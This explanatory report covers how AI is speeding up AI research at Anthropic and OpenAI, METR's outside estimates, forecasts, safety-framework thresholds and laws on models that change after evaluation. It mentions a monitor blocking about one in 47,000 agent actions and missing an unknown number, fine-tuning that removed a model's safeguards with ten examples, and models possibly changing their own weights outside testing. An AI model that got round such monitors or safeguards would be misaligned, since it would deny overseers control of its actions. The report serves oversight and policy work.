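Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some arithmetic from the discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR shows why. If engineers spend as much time on other work, such as planning, as on coding, even instant coding could only double their output. So if code output rises eightfold, either the other work took at most an eighth of their time, or it sped up too, or much of the new code is worth less than the old.

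The fourth measure is the closest to self-improvement because Claude was speeding up the training of a neural network. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same code four times as fast. But people set the goal and the tests in advance, and Anthropic warns against interpreting the result as a speed-up of real training.

Two of the company's experiments tested the harder skill of deciding what to try. In the first, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring,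 and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

The second experiment used 129 moments at which an Anthropic researcher had made a poor choice about what to do next. Claude saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A second Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared that step with the researcher's. The second Claude preferred the model's step 64% of the time for the best model in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's step only about 20% of the time. The model was therefore useful as a second opinion, but the 64% result does not show that it had better judgement than the researchers.

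### The 26% figure

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing regular figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The best-known figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. This figure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, which counts as leading, the AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

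*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into a hierarchy whose finest tier has 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of AI involvement. Over 90% of the work reached at least the level of collaboration between people and AI, and none was fully autonomous. Claude led 26% of the work, up from below 1% in February.

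The share of tasks led by Claude has risen steeply, but it doesn't measure how fast the company works. If Claude led a quarter of the work and people took as long to check it as they once took to do it, the company would move no faster. The share also doesn't show whether the remaining tasks are the ones that determine how good the next model is. The model that grades the work is from the same family as the model that does it, which is a reason to want the outside evaluators Anthropic plans to bring in.

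Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). A monitoring system screened every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. With over a billion decisions that month, this comes to more than 21,000 blocked actions. This count excludes any harmful actions the monitor failed to recognise.

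### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reports that its agents run for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour in its research organisation.

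This figure measures how long agents run, not how much work they complete. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails adds a full workday, eight times as much as a better agent that finishes the same task in one hour. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

The same account also shows how much work people still do. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

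### An outside estimate of the speed-up

None of these measures shows directly whether models are improving faster. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to find out. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores of unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

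The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would make two years' worth of progress in a year, and AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. AI helped mainly by assisting people. According to a summary by Globaia, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model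 training by itself.

Outsiders can't check most of what companies report about AI building its successors. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

Another possible explanation, from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic's acceleration was a one-time gain from using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast when the company introduced this training in 2024, and coding agents were then too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so they may have made the same gain later. This fits METR's view that causes other than AI assistance mattered in late 2025.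 It is harder to reconcile with the 80% estimate for October 2026, but that estimate is a guess based largely on unpublished evidence.

### What OpenAI's falling loss can show

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text after the first and largest stage of training. OpenAI tested the models on text from its own codebase that was not in the training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

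With natural logarithms, a fall of 0.022 raises the model's typical probability for the correct next token by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by about 17%. A model that typically gave the correct token a 50% probability would reach 51% after a year at the old rate and 58% after a year at the new one.

The curve can't show what caused the sudden drop. AI may have found better training methods, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then a model from around March 2026 combined those two years of research. Solving the old problems, applying the accumulated ideas and using more computing power could produce the same drop, even if people came up with all the ideas. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how much computing power each run used and which of the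 new methods AI helped to find.

Loss also does not measure the effects of later training. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Conversely, OpenAI's loss showed a sharp break that did not appear in capability indexes. METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

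### Forecasts and bottlenecks

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the acceleration to continue. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports unanimous agreement among its contributors that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. The spread in METR's results shows how uncertain such estimates are, and a forecast must also assume that the speed-up will grow.

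Progress may be slower because AI has not sped up every part of research. Suppose a project takes ten days: four to write code, four to run experiments on scarce chips and two to decide what to do. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 days, so progress is only about 1.6 times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks, and says computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

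But research can also reduce a bottleneck. If AI also finds a way to run the experiments with half the computation, the same project takes 4.4 days and progress is 2.3 times as fast. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the current acceleration. In its assessment, METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. That period covers most of the AI Futures Project's window for 2027, though the finding applies to only one company. In Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, the pace would depend on the supply of computing power and on how quickly AI systems found ways to use less of it.

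### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are companies' own rules for when a model needs stronger protection or further tests. Their thresholds for AI research are mostly based on what a model can do or how much it speeds up progress, so they apply whether or not a successor inherits its predecessor's weights.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also has two thresholds, one for substantially faster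 progress and one for fully automating a research team's work.

Anthropic's early warning threshold has proved hard to apply. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just under 2 and a higher value was considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company's choice of method can determine whether its estimate is above or below 2.

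A threshold for pace has an advantage if weights keep changing, because it does not depend on any one checkpoint. But the tests behind it still take time. METR published its review 113 days after July 15, and a model updated every five hours, as Cursor's Composer can be, would have gone through about 540 versions in that time. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers small updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in ability, so someone has to notice the increase before the framework requires an evaluation.

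OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies also set common limits on pretraining loss, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic welcomes the idea of shared measures but notes that this one omits reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A company held to a loss limit would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning. The limit would also miss most changes a model made to its own weights after pretraining.

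Restricting one model can shift work to others. In August 2026, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and restricted it to more secure environments. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, researchers' use of computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week. Their use for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

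### Laws on training, release and later changes

A rule can apply to a training run, a release or a fixed checkpoint. If it applies to a checkpoint that evaluators tested, the approval can stay in place after the weights change, even though the tested model is no longer the one in use. In-cell learning lets an operator recover the original file, which helps to undo a change but doesn't make the old test results apply to the changed model.

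The European Union's AI Act deals with this most directly. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a general-purpose model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes everything its developer later does to the model, before or after release. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, must therefore still assess and reduce that risk when the weights change. A voluntary code of practice adds that developers should update their safety report when further training undermines its conclusions, and at least every six months for their most capable models.

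The rules are weaker when someone other than the original provider changes a model. The guidelines treat that person or company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, and so would a model that rewrote its own weights without a training run. Yet Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's safeguards with ten examples, so computation is a poor guide to how much a change matters. A long series of small updates might exceed the threshold if regulators counted them together.

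The Act also has a provision for systems that continue to learn, but it applies to high-risk uses such as hiring. Such a system does not need a new assessment after a change if the provider specified the change in advance and the original assessment covered it. This suits a product that adjusts within known limits, but it would be hard to apply to a system that chose its own changes, because the provider would have to describe them before the system chose them.

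California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers must publish a report before they release a new model or a substantially modified one. They must also explain how they decide when a modification is substantial, which leaves much of the decision to them. The law also requires them to address catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which is relevant here because companies often use unreleased models for their internal AI research.

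Such laws give the public little information about self-improvement, so outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that the early transparency requirements do not focus on signs of progress in automating AI research.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Under its timetable, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Auditors examining a company's procedures could check whether it retests models after changing them, but whether they will have to depends on those standards.

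Congress had three major proposals before it in early December 2026, none of them law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how well they could deal with weights that change after an evaluation:

| Proposal | Distinctive provision | Effect on a model that changes later |
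|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator could act, but would first have to learn of a dangerous change |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release of an advanced model | Covered by the approval rule only if the changed model counts as a new release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm to others, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow | Liability would follow what the model does, whichever weights it has at the time |

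Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act could also see changes to models that a company had not released. But most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months, and the AI Futures Project thinks AI will probably have replaced the best human researchers by then.
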